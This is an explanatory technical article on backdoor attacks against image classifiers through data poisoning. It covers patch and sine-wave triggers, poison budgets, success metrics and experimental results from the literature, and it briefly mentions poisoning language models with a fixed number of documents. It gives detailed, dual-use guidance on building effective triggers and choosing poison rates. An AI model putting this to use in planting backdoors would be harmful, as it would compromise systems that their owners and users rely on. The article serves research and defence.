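# Patch and Periodic Trigger Backdoors in Image Classifiers

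## What an image backdoor is and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that makes the network output a specific label whenever a specific pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. An attacker chooses both the trigger and the label. The network works as its owner expects on pictures without the trigger, so the owner may never notice the backdoor.

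Two kinds of trigger recur throughout the research. A patch trigger overwrites only a few neighbouring pixels. A periodic trigger adds a faint repeating signal, usually a sine wave, to the whole image. If the signal is visible, it looks like stripes.

Attackers usually plant either kind of backdoor by data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to plant a backdoor in an image classifier this way, in *BadNets*.

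### Trucks that become deer

A small example from *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) illustrates all the definitions. Hayase and Oh trained a network to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. The attacker wants this network to classify a truck as a deer whenever faint vertical stripes are laid over the truck. Truck is the source class, which is the true class of the images under attack, and deer is the target class.

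In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a truck photograph at random, adds the stripes, labels the result "deer" and puts it into the training set. Doing this *m* times gives *m* poison images, and *m* is called the poison budget. Someone else then trains the network on the clean and poison images in the ordinary way. Shape, colour and background account for nearly every label in the set, but not for those of the poison images, which look like trucks and are labelled "deer". The stripes are the one thing those images share, so training reduces the error on them by tying the stripes to the label. With 100 poison images, the trained network classified 79.1% of striped test trucks as deer. Hayase and Oh call this method the sampling baseline, because it draws its images at random and leaves the trigger unmodified, and they compare more elaborate attacks with it.

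The trigger function *T* turns a clean image into a triggered one. A CIFAR image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and *T* takes one such list and returns another. For the stripes it is plain addition, with the same pattern Δ for every image:

$$T(x) = x + \Delta$$

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, require that *T*(*x*) stay within a small distance of *x* and that the network give *T*(*x*) the target label with probability close to one. What counts as a small distance depends on the trigger. A patch changes very few pixels, some of them a great deal, while stripes change almost every pixel slightly. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a distance cannot always be stated for triggers that bend the image.

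### What the attacker and the trainer control

In most of this work, the attacker contributes data. Hayase and Oh point to training sets that developers scrape from public sites with little quality control. Abad and Franch's team describe an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to train on it.

A backdoor attacker must insert the poison images before training and, after deployment, add the trigger to the image that the network is meant to misclassify. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In the truck case, the attacker also chooses the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot choose labels and may alter only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

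The attacker's knowledge varies more. The sampling baseline requires little more than some truck photographs and the class names. Hayase and Oh's optimised attack assumes knowledge of the network's architecture and the training data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) make a similar assumption, arguing that most developers use the same standard architectures and that public datasets exist for most kinds of input. Security researchers call an attacker with full knowledge white-box, one with almost none black-box, and any in between gray-box.

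The trainer controls the rest: the architecture, the training code, the length of training, any random cropping or flipping of images, and whether to filter the data first. Defence papers commonly also assume the trainer has a small set of images known to be clean. In 2017, Gu and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, a malicious hired trainer who can even set the network's weights by hand, while the customer can only check the finished network's accuracy. A success rate measured under that assumption does not apply to an attacker who can only add images.

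### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Write *f* for the trained network, *y* for the true class of an image *x*, and *t* for the target class. Two probabilities over test images describe the outcome, here in the form that *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives them:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

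The second, which some papers call poison test accuracy, is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 trucks, so 79.1% means the network classified 791 striped trucks as deer.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little without each other. If the attacker's target class is "deer", a network that labels every image "deer" has an attack success rate of 100%, even with no backdoor. A defence that made the network label every image "truck" would cut the rate to zero and look perfect on that measure alone. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80% reported the attack success rate.

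Normal clean accuracy also hides the attack. NIST notes that poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance usually reveals itself through a large drop in ordinary performance metrics. A backdoor causes no such drop. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 96.7% to 100% on two sets of small greyscale images. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on handwritten digits, and the largest loss on pictures of clothing was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. These results show that a backdoor can coexist with normal accuracy. They are weak evidence of how hard it is to plant one in a large classifier, because the datasets are easy and some of the models were far simpler than a deep network.

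### The zero-poison rate

A network trained on clean data still classifies some striped trucks as deer, because it makes ordinary mistakes and the stripes, being a distortion, may cause a few more. Its attack success rate is called the zero-poison rate, and only the increase above that rate is due to the poisoning.

For the truck case, Hayase and Oh measured a zero-poison rate of 5.5% with stripes and 6.2% with a 3 × 3 pixel patch. One randomly chosen striped poison image gave 5.9%, which is only four more trucks in a thousand than with no poison. Ten images gave 21.3%, of which about 16 points are due to the poison.

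The zero-poison baseline is imprecise when the test set is small. The same authors also attacked a network that separates two ImageNet classes, "slot" (a slot machine) and "Australian terrier", and tested it on 50 images. The zero-poison rate was 10% for a network trained from scratch and 0% for one pretrained on ImageNet. With 50 images, each image changes the rate by two percentage points. The 10% rate represents five successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%.

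Papers also differ in which images they count when measuring attack success. Abad and Franch's team report that clean networks assigned triggered images to the target class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which they describe as close to random chance. But their clean CIFAR-10 networks were 79% and 88% accurate, so if the errors fell evenly on the nine wrong labels, only about 1% to 2% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class. The reported rates match the target class's share of all the images (one class in 10, in 100 and in 200), so the count probably included images that already belonged to the target class. On a two-class task, counting this way would give a rate near 50% even without a backdoor. A 10% success rate can therefore mean that a backdoor has no effect in one paper and a weak effect in another.

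The baseline matters most when the trigger can fool a clean network without any poisoning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and reached a success rate of 99.87% with a patch and 99.91% with a perturbation computed separately for each image. On a clean network, the rates were 0.52% for the patch and 74.82% for the perturbation, so poisoning added about 99 percentage points to the patch's success rate and 25 to the perturbation's.

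### Backdoors and adversarial examples

The perturbation in that comparison produces an adversarial example, a test image with small changes computed to make a network misclassify it. The attacker uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the wanted label's score the most, and follows it in many small steps within a fixed limit per pixel. This doesn't require access to the training data. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker introduces a backdoor. The zero-poison rate distinguishes the two by measuring whether a pattern already works on a clean network, and so exploits an existing weakness, or works only after poisoning, and so relies on a backdoor.

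Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations can overlap in practice. Huang and colleagues deliberately used adversarial perturbations as triggers and benefited from both effects. Abad and Franch's team argue that a backdoored network also responds to patterns unlike the planted one. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, an ordinary adversarial search aimed at the target class succeeded on 98% of images while changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. They acknowledge that such a search may reach the target class without using the backdoor. Under the same limit, Huang and colleagues moved about 76% of images to the target class on a clean network, using perturbations computed on a different network, so much of the 98% may not depend on the backdoor.

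### Poison budgets as counts and as fractions

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and Hayase and Oh trained on 80% of the trucks and deer, or 8,000 clean images. Ten poison images are 0.125% of that number, but only 0.02% of the full CIFAR-10 training set. Readers therefore need both the percentage and the count to know how many images the attacker planted and how much clean data the model was trained on.

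There is evidence that the number of poison examples often matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), a study of models that learn from images with captions, 300 poison images worked equally well among 50,000 training examples and among 3 million. With only 75 poison images, the attack remained effective with up to a million training examples but weakened at two and three million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where 250 poison documents sufficed whether they made up 0.0035% of the training text or 0.00016%. Neither study concerns ordinary image classifiers, so for those it is safer to report both the number and the share.

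Poisoning fractions also need a stated denominator. The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues divides the number of altered images by the size of the training set, while the defence paper *NT-ML* (2025) divides it by the total of clean and poisoned images. The difference is negligible for ten images in 8,000, but adding 1,000 images to a set of that size gives 12.5% by the first formula and 11.1% by the second. Clean-label papers may mean a share of the target class. Turner and colleagues describe 25% poisoning on CIFAR-10 using only target-class images, which must mean a quarter of one class, or 1,250 images, because a whole class is only 10% of the data. The most common rates in defence papers are 1% and 5%, or 500 and 2,500 images on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

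### The datasets

ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most backdoor experiments use something smaller.

| Dataset | Classes | Pixels | Training images | One class as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Imagenette | 10 | typically 224 × 224 | about 9,500 | about 10% |
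| ImageNet-100 | 100 | typically 224 × 224 | about 130,000 | about 1% |
| Two-class ImageNet subsets | 2 | typically 224 × 224 | up to about 2,600 | about 50% |

Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as church and parachute. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes, but the selection varies between papers. The last column shows the upper limit on clean-label poisoning. For example, an attacker who may alter only one class of CIFAR-100 can poison at most 1% of the data.

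The most obvious reason to work with subsets is to reduce computation. An experiment on poison budgets requires training a new network for every budget and every trigger. Hayase and Oh's method also requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of training images, so going from 8,000 images to all 50,000 would multiply it by about 240. A subset also lets the researcher choose the pair of classes. An earlier study had found the chosen pair, truck and deer, relatively hard to backdoor because the two classes are so easy to distinguish.

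Testing on a subset of classes doesn't show how well the attack works among many classes. With two labels, the stripes only have to outweigh the evidence for one other class, and the result doesn't cover classes such as frogs and ships. Image size also matters, because a 3 × 3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR image but only 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image. For defences, there is direct evidence that small-scale results transfer badly. Abad and Krček's team found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the digit set MNIST, and only about 20% on full ImageNet. When the team ran a selection of defences on full ImageNet, only one suppressed the backdoor and kept the classifier usable.

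### The networks

Four families of network come up repeatedly. A residual network, or ResNet, adds each block's input to its output, where a block is a group of layers. This makes very deep networks trainable. A wide residual network uses the same design but has fewer layers and more channels per layer; Hayase and Oh used one with about 10 million parameters for the truck and deer experiment. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) that borrows many design choices from transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and lets information pass between any two of them.

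ResNets are the most common test models in the defence literature, and the 2025 review describes vision transformers as largely unexplored.

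## Patch triggers

Two arrays, each the size of the image, describe a patch trigger. The mask *M* is 1 at the pixels to replace and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern *P* holds the new colours. The triggered image is

$$T(x) = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot P$$

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, call this operation stamping. The mask can also hold values between 0 and 1, which makes the patch see-through. With a white pattern (255) over an image value of 127, a mask value of 1 gives 255 and a mask value of 0.2 gives about 153.

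The size of the change a patch makes depends on the image underneath, because *T*(*x*) − *x* = *M* ⊙ (*P* − *x*). A white patch on a white wall changes nothing, whereas stripes add the same values to every photograph.

### The size of the change and its frequencies

On a CIFAR image, a 3 × 3 patch covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.88%. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch overwrites 27 of the 3,072 numbers. If the image is a uniform mid-grey and the patch is black and white, each of those numbers moves by about 127 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual measure of the total change is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

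$$\sqrt{27 \times 127^2} \approx 660$$

Adding a white patch to a black background would produce a change with a norm of about 1,325. A change with a norm of 660 spread evenly over the whole image would alter each pixel value by only 12 steps, which is closer to how a faint stripe works.

A change this concentrated in space must be spread out in frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow shifts in brightness to patterns that alternate at every pixel, and each wave covers the whole image. A change to only nine pixels requires many waves that add up inside the patch and cancel everywhere else. One colour channel of a CIFAR image has 1,024 frequency components, and none of them can hold more than 9/1,024 (0.88%) of the energy (the squared norm) of a nine-pixel change. On a grey background, a plain white patch reaches this limit at the lowest frequency and a checkered patch reaches it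 at the highest. In the extreme case of a one-pixel change, every component has equal energy.

Early filters in a convolutional network cover small blocks, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels, so a single filter can match an entire patch.

### BadNets: digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues saw this happen in their 2017 experiments on the MNIST digit dataset. Their network had two convolutional layers and was 99.5% accurate. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in clean images.

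Gu and colleagues used the single pixel to attack all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example making the network label triggered 1s as 5s. In every case, at least 99.91% of the triggered test digits received the attacker's label, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit. This attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Plots of the first-layer filters in the networks trained for this version showed some that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger.

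A bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark is about the easiest trigger for a classifier to learn. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' work is a hired trainer who controls the training settings, so in some runs they also changed the step size and batch size to make training converge. They describe poisoning 10% of the training set as a small amount.

The traffic-sign experiment was closer to a real application. Its detector found signs in photographs taken from a car and classified them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to the sign. The backdoored detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without poisoning,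 but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph, in which the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues found no visible trigger filters in the first layer of the sign detector. They suggest that the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present, and these kept responding after the team retrained the final layers to classify Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 100 cut accuracy on triggered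 signs to 30.8%, which is good evidence that the neurons carry the backdoor, although accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%.

### One pixel, a square or a faint square

A 3 × 3 patch in a corner remains the standard trigger for CIFAR. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a plain white patch, while *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a checkered one and enlarges it to 9 × 9 for Tiny ImageNet.

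In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) made patch attacks harder to detect by lowering the poisoning rate of each one to the minimum that still gave a success rate of roughly 90%. The table lists those rates, with the success rates in brackets. Each is an average over ten networks trained with relabelled poison images.

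| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch, 3 × 3 (5 × 5 on Tiny ImageNet) | 0.1% (99.9%) | 0.1% (97.9%) | 1% (95.7%) |
| One pixel shifted by 75 steps (four pixels on Tiny ImageNet) | 0.5% (91.3%) | 1.1% (90.8%) | 5% (89.1%) |
| Faint 3 × 3 patch, mask value 0.2 | 5% (96.9%) | 0.5% (98.1%) | 10% (95.2%) |

The opaque patch needed the fewest poison images on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it needed 50, against 250 for the single pixel and 2,500 for the faint patch. These counts are only roughly comparable because the success rates differ, and the opaque patch's rate of 99.9% suggests that fewer than 50 images would have reached 90%. Which of the other two triggers needed more images varies by dataset, so it isn't clear whether making a patch smaller or making it fainter increases the number more.

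Yang and colleagues also poisoned images from just one source class. On CIFAR-10, the network then classified 92% of that class's images with the opaque patch as the target class, but it did the same for 54% of patched images from the other non-target classes. It had largely learned to respond to the patch regardless of the object in the image.

### Stickers and other objects

A physical trigger doesn't require the attacker to edit the photo. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven kinds of object, including dot stickers, sunglasses and white tape, and trained three face-recognition networks on the pictures. A quarter of the training images were poisoned. Five of the objects reached success rates of 94% or more on all three networks, and white tape did so on two but reached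 only 81% on the third.

Clip-on earrings were much weaker, at 58% to 85%, and reduced clean accuracy. Wenger and colleagues attributed this to placement, because the networks relied on features in the middle of the face and made little use of its edge. In a smaller test on nine object classes, a yellow emoji sticker worked more than 90% of the time once 10% of the training images were poison. These poisoning rates are far higher than the 0.1% in the table. The networks were also pretrained, and the face dataset had only 535 clean photographs, so the results show that ordinary objects can work as triggers but give little evidence of how few poison images they need.

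### Fixed and random positions

Most attackers put the patch in the same place in every image, which makes the backdoor easy to learn but also easy to break. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner, then moved the square in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them did not weaken it.

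Flipping the test image left to right had an even larger effect, reducing success to about 1%. An attacker can get around this by putting a copy of the patch in every corner, since the flip only swaps the corners and a 3 × 3 checkerboard is its own mirror image. Turner and colleagues put the patch in all four corners of their correctly labelled poison images, and their attack still worked on more than 95% of flipped images in Li and colleagues' tests.

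The more general solution is to vary the position during training. Li and colleagues randomly flipped and resized the poison images, which made the backdoor much more robust to such changes at test time. *SFIBA* (2025) does the opposite and uses position to distinguish target classes. Each class has its own block of the image, with a gap around it so that shifts and rotations in training don't make the blocks overlap. How far a fixed patch can move and still trigger the backdoor also depends on the type of network. *PASTA* (2026) reports vision transformers that respond to a patch in places where it never appeared during training.

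Random cropping during training gives the attacker a reason to place the patch in the centre of the image. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) proves that a central patch is the most likely to remain whole after a random crop. The proof is for models that learn without labels, but the same geometry applies to classifiers. The usual procedure on CIFAR adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. Of the 81 possible windows, only 25 contain a full 3 × 3 corner patch, while all 81 contain a central one. However, the crops that keep the corner patch also move it around, which should make the backdoor less sensitive to small shifts.

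### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

In 2023, Abad and colleagues varied all four factors together in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*. They used black, white and green square patches with sides of 4%, 6% and 8% of the image's width, placed in the middle or a corner. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images. They tested ResNet-152 and three older convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They repeated each setting five times, training more than 10,000 backdoored networks in total.

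Patch size had the largest effect on the attack's success rate. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and a black patch in the bottom-right corner, widening the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate from 40% to more than 90%. A similar change raised GoogLeNet's success rate from about 10% to more than 80%. The poisoning rate made a large difference when the patch was small but very little when it was large. Comparing the effects of size and poisoning rate is reasonably fair, because doubling the side of the patch quadruples its area, and the poisoning rates also spanned a fourfold range.

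The best patch position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all four corners worked about equally well. Patches below 8% mostly failed in the middle, where success stayed around 10% for every network except AlexNet. On Tiny ImageNet, however, patches worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are less often centred, but they did not test the explanation directly.

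The effect of colour depended on the background, as the formula predicts. In MNIST images, where the corners are already black, black corner patches had little effect, while white ones worked. On Tiny ImageNet, corner patches usually had success rates near zero, but a large green one reached up to 40%. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the attack success rate on GoogLeNet was about 10% with a small black patch and almost 90% with a white one, at the same size and poisoning rate. Colour mattered much less in more recent work on object detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) replaced a blue square with green, red, yellow and multicoloured ones and found very similar success rates.

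Two features of the 2023 study limit how far its numbers apply. First, Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images to 128 × 128 pixels, so the patches were equivalent to 1.3 to 2.6 original pixels on each side. The CIFAR-10 results on size therefore concern only patches smaller than the standard 3 × 3. Second, they used networks pretrained on ImageNet and froze most of the layers. They found that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. The attack's success rate on AlexNet was nearly zero when all the feature layers were frozen. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and needed a poisoning rate of only 0.1% for a 3 × 3 patch.

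Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, also trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but tested much larger patches. With only ten poison images and a patch of random colours in the middle, the attack's success rate on one network was 26.5% for an 8 × 8 patch, 60.3% for 11 × 11, 81.0% for 14 × 14 and 89.9% for 17 × 17. The 17 × 17 patch covers 28% of the image, so it is hard to hide. With 50 or more poison images, patch size barely mattered. In both studies, a larger patch could make up for fewer poison images, and either factor stopped mattering once the other was large enough.

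### How patch strength trades against poison images

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive a formula for this trade-off in a simplified two-class model. Write α for the strength of the trigger and φ for the fraction of source-class images that the attacker poisons. If the model's internal features stay fixed and only the final weights learn, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as φ falls:

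$$\alpha \propto \varphi^{-1/2}$$

If the features adapt to the data, as they do in ordinary training, the exponent is only −1/4. With a hundredth as many poison images, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong for one that learns its features. In experiments on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger than those with fixed features at every poison fraction. This fits Abad and colleagues' finding that frozen layers make a backdoor harder to plant.

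The norm of an opaque patch grows in proportion to its width, so making a 3 × 3 patch 3.2 times as strong would take a width of nine or ten pixels, and making it ten times as strong would take 30 pixels, nearly the whole CIFAR image. This rough estimate treats a wider patch as a stronger version of the same trigger, which the theory does not strictly cover.

A stronger patch in training can also backfire. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2 × 2 corner patch and 5% poison. They kept the patch at a fixed strength in the test images and varied its strength in the training images. Success rose to a peak and then declined. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the weight *w* that the model learns to give the trigger is approximately

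$$w(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

with *A*, *B* and *C* depending on the data and the poison fraction. When the training patch is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poison images. A weaker patch at test time then gets too little push from that small weight. The weight is largest at α = √(*B*/*C*), and since *C* shrinks with the poison fraction, an attacker with fewer poison images should use a stronger training patch.

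This is consistent with the finding that bigger patches work better. If the attacker uses the same strength at test time as in training, the total push is α × *w*(α), which rises with α and then levels off. The decline in *w*(α) matters for attackers who can't make the test patch as strong as they like, for example because it has to be a small sticker on a stop sign.

Flynn and colleagues also show that a trigger works best along directions in which the training images vary least. Natural photographs vary least in their finest detail, so a checkered patch should work better than a plain one of the same size.

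### Newer results on size

Research on related tasks suggests that enlarging a patch helps only up to a small size. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested square patches from 1 to 96 pixels wide, at a 5% poisoning rate, on models that learn to control a vehicle by imitation. The attack almost always worked with patches 5 to 10 pixels wide, and larger patches did not improve it.

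In some results, the attack weakens once the patch grows past a certain size. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tested a model that groups images from ten ImageNet classes without labels. A 50 × 50 patch cut accuracy on triggered images from 89.0% to 73.3%, while a 40 × 40 patch cut it to 82.9% and a 60 × 60 patch to 79.4%. The paper suggests that an oversized patch interferes with the image's content and stops acting as a compact shortcut. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that label every pixel, where the attack worked best with a patch about an eighth as wide as the target object. Neither task is ordinary classification, and Koffas found no decline in classifiers even at 17 × 17, so an attacker with very few poison images may still gain from a large patch.

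Larger patches also raise the zero-poison rate, because they disturb the image more. *BadBone* (2026), which plants backdoors in pretrained networks that users later adapt to new tasks, reports a zero-poison rate of 13.5% for a patch of size 5 and 17.0% for size 10. The backdoored networks reached 98% success with larger patches, so most of that success came from the backdoor, but comparing patch sizes still requires a separate zero-poison rate for each size.

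## Periodic triggers

The standard periodic trigger is the sine wave that Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, added to photographs of traffic signs:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here *i* is the row of a pixel, *j* is its column and *m* is the number of columns. The row does not appear on the right-hand side, so every pixel in a column changes by the same amount and the wave looks like vertical stripes. Swapping rows and columns would make the stripes horizontal. The amplitude Δ is the largest change to any pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the frequency *f* is the number of full waves across the image. Barni and colleagues add the same wave to all three colour channels, which makes the stripes lighter and darker without colouring them. Later papers call this trigger SIG.

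Take an image 32 pixels wide, with Δ = 20 and *f* = 6. One wave is 32/6 ≈ 5.3 pixels long. Rounded to whole steps, the first eight columns change by +18, +14, −8, −20, −8, +14, +18 and 0, and the next eight by the same amounts with the signs reversed. The square of a sine averages one half over whole waves, so the L2 norm over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image is

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{3072}{2}} = 20 \times 39.2 \approx 784$$

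A fainter wave with Δ = 6 and *f* = 8 repeats the values +6, 0, −6, 0 every 4 pixels and has a norm of about 235.

These figures assume that the trigger pushes no pixel value outside the range 0 to 255. Clipping sets any value beyond that range to the nearest limit, so 250 plus 20 becomes 255. In a pure white area only the dark half of each wave remains, and in a pure black area only the bright half. The same Δ therefore changes a photograph with an overexposed sky less than one with mostly medium tones.

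### Stripes and patches in frequency

The Fourier transform describes each colour channel of a CIFAR image as a sum of 1,024 waves, each with its own coefficient. Writing θ for 2π*jf*/*m* and ι for the square root of −1, the sine is

$$\sin\theta = \frac{e^{\iota\theta} - e^{-\iota\theta}}{2\iota}$$

If *f* is a whole number below *m*/2, the two terms on the right are two of the transform's basis waves, with frequencies +*f* and −*f*, so all other coefficients are zero. The stripes therefore cover the whole image but have only two nonzero coefficients per channel, whereas a patch covering a few pixels has many.

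| | 3 × 3 black and white patch on mid-grey | Sine, Δ = 20, *f* = 6 | Sine, Δ = 6, *f* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed, of 1,024 | 9 | 896 | 512 |
| Largest change to a value | about 127 | 20 | 6 |
| L2 norm | about 660 | about 784 | about 235 |
| Largest share of a channel's energy in one coefficient | at most 0.88% | 50% | 50% |

The stronger sine changes the image more in total than the patch does, even though it changes no pixel value by more than 20 steps. Shifting or mirroring the image moves the stripes sideways but doesn't change their frequency, so a periodic trigger doesn't depend on a fixed location.

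A sinusoidal trigger does not always have exactly two nonzero Fourier coefficients. With a fractional frequency such as 6.5, the wave does not repeat a whole number of times across the image, so its energy leaks into neighbouring coefficients. Clipping also adds new frequencies. At *f* = 16 in a 32-pixel image, the formula gives zero in every column because it samples the wave only where it crosses zero. Shifting the wave by a quarter of its length produces the finest possible stripes, which alternate at every pixel.

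### The ramp

For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a simpler signal that does not repeat:

$$v(i,j) = \frac{j\Delta}{m}$$

This ramp brightens the image from left to right, reaching Δ at the right edge. MNIST digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a gradual change in brightness is hard for people to see but easy for a network to detect. The ramp also never darkens a pixel, so it is not clipped on a black background.

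Barni and colleagues judged the ramp unsuitable for traffic signs because it would be hard to detect in complex, textured photographs, and their tests confirmed this. A plausible reason is that most of the ramp's energy is in the lowest frequencies, where photographs already vary widely because of shadows and uneven lighting. A wave that repeats six times across the image has a higher frequency, where photographs vary less.

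### Results on digits

Barni and colleagues used a clean-label attack, altering only images of the target class and leaving their labels correct. The network can already classify those images from their content, so training on them pushes it less toward learning the signal than training on relabelled images would. The attacker must alter enough images for the network to learn the signal, but altering too many could make the network depend on it and misclassify clean images of the target class.

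They trained a network with four convolutional layers on MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images per digit. They set the ramp strength to Δ = 30 in training and tried four strengths at test time. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over all test digits except the target.

| Target digit | Share of target class altered | Test Δ = 30 | Δ = 40 | Δ = 60 | Δ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
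| 2 | 20% | 77 | 83 | 91 | 93 |
| 2 | 30% | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 2 | 40% | 85 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | 20% | 23 | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| 4 | 30% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 4 | 40% | 69 | 77 | 88 | 92 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 7 | 30% | 49 | 61 | 77 | 87 |
| 7 | 40% | 70 | 77 | 86 | 90 |
| 9 | 20% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 89 |
| 9 | 30% | 73 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 9 | 40% | 91 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

The attack's success rate fell rapidly when less than 20% of the target class was poisoned. Even at 20%, it depended heavily on the target digit. With the trigger at the same strength as in training, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the digit 2 and 23% for the digit 4. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout.

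A stronger ramp at test time raised the attack's success rate in every row. For the digit 7 with 30% of the class altered, increasing the test ramp from 30 to 80 raised success from 49% to 87%. This suits the attacker, since the trainer may inspect the training images but never sees the test images in advance. It also fits the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, in which training fixes the weight on the trigger, so a stronger trigger at test time pushes the output further towards the target class. However, Barni and colleagues don't report the success rate without poisoning, and a ramp of 80 may cause some errors on a clean network too.

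The paper describes the share of images that had to be altered as an order of magnitude larger than the 1% to 4% it gives for attacks with relabelled images. These shares may not be comparable, because the paper does not state what the 1% to 4% is a share of. A fifth of the training images of one digit is 1,200 images, or only 2% of the whole MNIST training set.

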